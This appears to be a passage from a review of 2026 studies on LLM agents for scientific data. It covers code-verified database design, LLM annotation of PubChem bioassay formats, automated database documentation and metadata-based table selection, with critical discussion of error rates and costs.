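Code can also check an agent's decisions against the data. *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that loads scientific tables into a database. One of its datasets, from a study of respiratory viruses, has clinical records in seven files, and the subject numbers restart from 1 in each file. If a program identifies people by number alone and keeps one row per number, 151 people become 30 and most samples are attached to the wrong person, yet the database loads without an error.

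The system works as follows:

1. A program summarises each file and measures, for example, which columns have a unique value in every row.
2. A language model reads the summaries, but not the full data, and proposes how to arrange and connect the tables.
3. A program tests the proposal with up to 39 kinds of check. If one fails, a model revises the proposal, and the program tests it again.
4. A person reviews and approves the design.
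5. A program prepares the data and sets aside any row or value it can't place, with a reason.
6. The person approves the load, and the program confirms that every value is either in the database or on the list of exceptions.

Rankothge and colleagues ran the design stage 20 times on four biomedical datasets, with Gemini 3.1 Pro proposing the designs. Nine of the first proposals failed a check, including one that identified people by subject number alone. The system repaired eight by itself, and a reviewer's one-line request fixed the ninth. The team then loaded each dataset once and accounted for all 45.1 million values.

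They report that the system caught every faulty proposal, but they counted a proposal as faulty only if it failed a check, so the count leaves out any mistake that no check covers. For example, no check tests which table a descriptive column belongs in, and the runs on one dataset differed in where they put such a column.

The team also planted nine errors, each in its own copy of the data.

| Planted error | What the system did |
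|---|---|
| A row with one value too few | Set the row aside |
| Three empty or "NA" cells | Loaded them as marked missing values |
| The word "high" among numbers | Set the value aside |
| A duplicated row | Set the 200 repeated values aside |
| A blank sample identifier | Set the row's 184 values aside |
| One sample listed with two different labels | Kept the first label and set the other aside |
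| A sample missing from the table of labels | Kept the sample without a label and logged it |
| A sample identifier with altered capital letters | Warned the reviewer and logged it |
| "about 12" in a numeric column | Replaced it with a missing value and logged it |

None of the nine planted errors passed silently, which is a good result for malformed data and for missing or contradictory labels. But when two labels conflict, the system keeps whichever comes first in the rows, which may be the wrong one. The planted errors also didn't include any plausible but false labels. If someone swapped the cancer subtypes of two patients, every identifier would still match and both subtypes would be valid, so these checks would miss the swap. Detecting it would require a test against the measurements, like the one that uses *XIST* to find samples with the wrong recorded sex.

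The system did turn one case of missing metadata into a visible error. An earlier version of a COVID-19 dataset identified proteins and gene transcripts only by gene symbol, which several measurements can share. The system set aside 32,453 rows as apparent duplicates instead of merging them, which led the team to the missing identifiers.

Calls to the language models cost between 19 and 43 cents per dataset. The reviewer's time and the work of writing the checks probably cost more. Rankothge and colleagues didn't run an ordinary coding agent on the same files, so it is unclear how many errors the system prevents.

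### Language models that fill in missing metadata

PubChem, a public chemistry database, has records of almost two million bioassays, tests of how a substance affects a biological system. Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, found that 36% of these records lack an assay format, a label that shows whether the test used, for instance, purified molecules, cells or whole organisms. Fewer than 0.1% have a format from the BioAssay Ontology, a more detailed standard vocabulary.

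The missing format is often clear from the free text in the record, so the team had seven language models read the text and choose a format. The team then compared the models' majority vote with existing labels from three sources.

| Source of the existing labels | Agreement with the models |
|---|---|
| ChEMBL, a curated database | 96% |
| BARD, whose labels were reviewed by scientists from the original projects | 86% |
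| Other contributors to PubChem | 65% |

The last two rows come from the same set of PubChem assays, so the models' measured accuracy depends heavily on whose labels serve as the standard. The human labels also conflict, with ChEMBL and BARD differing on 10% of the assays that both had labelled. Because 71% of the ChEMBL assays were cell-based, a program that always gave that answer would have scored 71%, which makes the 96% less impressive.

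A senior curator reviewed 17 assays on which the models had disagreed with ChEMBL. The curator agreed with the models on six immediately and on another six after seeing their evidence, and found their answer plausible in four more. In the remaining case, the curator sided with ChEMBL. The six later agreements are weaker evidence than the immediate ones, because a persuasive but wrong explanation can sway an expert. The review also couldn't detect errors that the models and ChEMBL shared.

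In the case the models lost, the test used the malaria parasite. Several models correctly described it as a single-celled organism but labelled the test as cell-based, even though the ontology's definitions count a single-celled organism as an organism. The human curator had at first made the same mistake about a test on yeast.

Labelling the roughly 700,000 records without a format would cost about $2,000 to $6,000, at $3 to $9 per 1,000 records. If 4% of the new labels were wrong, the labelling would also replace 28,000 empty fields with false labels, which are harder to spot than missing ones. The 4% is only the rate of disagreement with ChEMBL, and the real error rate could be higher or lower, especially if the unlabelled records have poorer descriptions.

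An archive could limit the harm by marking these labels as machine-generated and sending doubtful ones to a curator. A third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's medium-confidence labels differed from ChEMBL's, compared with at most 5% of any model's high-confidence labels. Good definitions also help. When van Weesep and colleagues removed the definitions of the formats from the prompt, 10.8% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers changed.

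Software can document whole databases in a similar way. *DBAutoDoc* (Nagarajan and Altman, 2026) presents a program that combines statistics with a language model to describe tables and find the links between them, for about 70 cents per 100 tables. In a test on a sample database, 75 of the 84 links proposed by the language model were correct. An agent that relied on one of the nine false links could join unrelated records. The program's statistical rules did much worse by themselves, with 15 correct links out of 76. Nagarajan and Altman work for the companies behind the program. The sample database is also public, so the model may have seen its structure in training.

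### Choosing data by its metadata

An agent can also use metadata to avoid unsuitable data before the analysis starts. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang, Arık and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Google that selects the tables needed for a question. The agent searches descriptions of the tables and reads a summary of each candidate. If something is unclear, it uses tools to check, for example, whether a table contains a certain place or whether two tables share identifiers. It then drops any table that adds nothing.

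They tested the agent on 104 tasks from six fields, including one collection of 1,498 astronomy tables. The score, called F1, combines *precision*, the share of selected tables that were needed, with *recall*, the share of needed tables that the agent selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a question needs four tables and the agent selects five, of which three are correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. The table shows the average scores with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

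| What the agent could use | F1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 82.3% | 7.0 |
| Search and checking tools | 83.5% | 10.6 |
| Search and table summaries | 85.5% | 6.8 |
| Search, summaries and checking tools | 88.6% | 8.0 |

An agent that explored the same tables with database queries, without this system, scored 77.9%. Because the model and the questions stayed the same, these results are fairly direct evidence that better metadata helps an agent find the right data. The summaries also made the checking tools more useful, apparently because the agent knew what to check. But the score measures only whether an agent chose the right tables, and an agent that did could still misread a column.

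Tables that the agent couldn't identify in advance caused the largest share of the F1 score's shortfall from 100%, at 31%. For example, to find how often a beach failed its water tests in the wettest summer on record, the agent first has to learn which summer was the wettest. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent ask for intermediate results. The accuracy of its final answers on such questions rose from 79.0% to 84.3%, but there were only ten questions, so the gain could be due to chance.

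The data owner has to produce the summaries, and the user pays for about 180,000 tokens of input per question. A language model writes the summaries from each table's statistics, so they can contain errors.

In a separate test with 758 questions, Zhang and colleagues added damaged and incomplete copies of the tables, and the agent never selected one. However, the metadata identified the bad copies. For one kind, the description began "Injected random NULLs into" and the table name ended in `_nulls`. The test shows that an agent can heed an accurate warning, but the mislabelled samples in the gene activity archives carried no warning.
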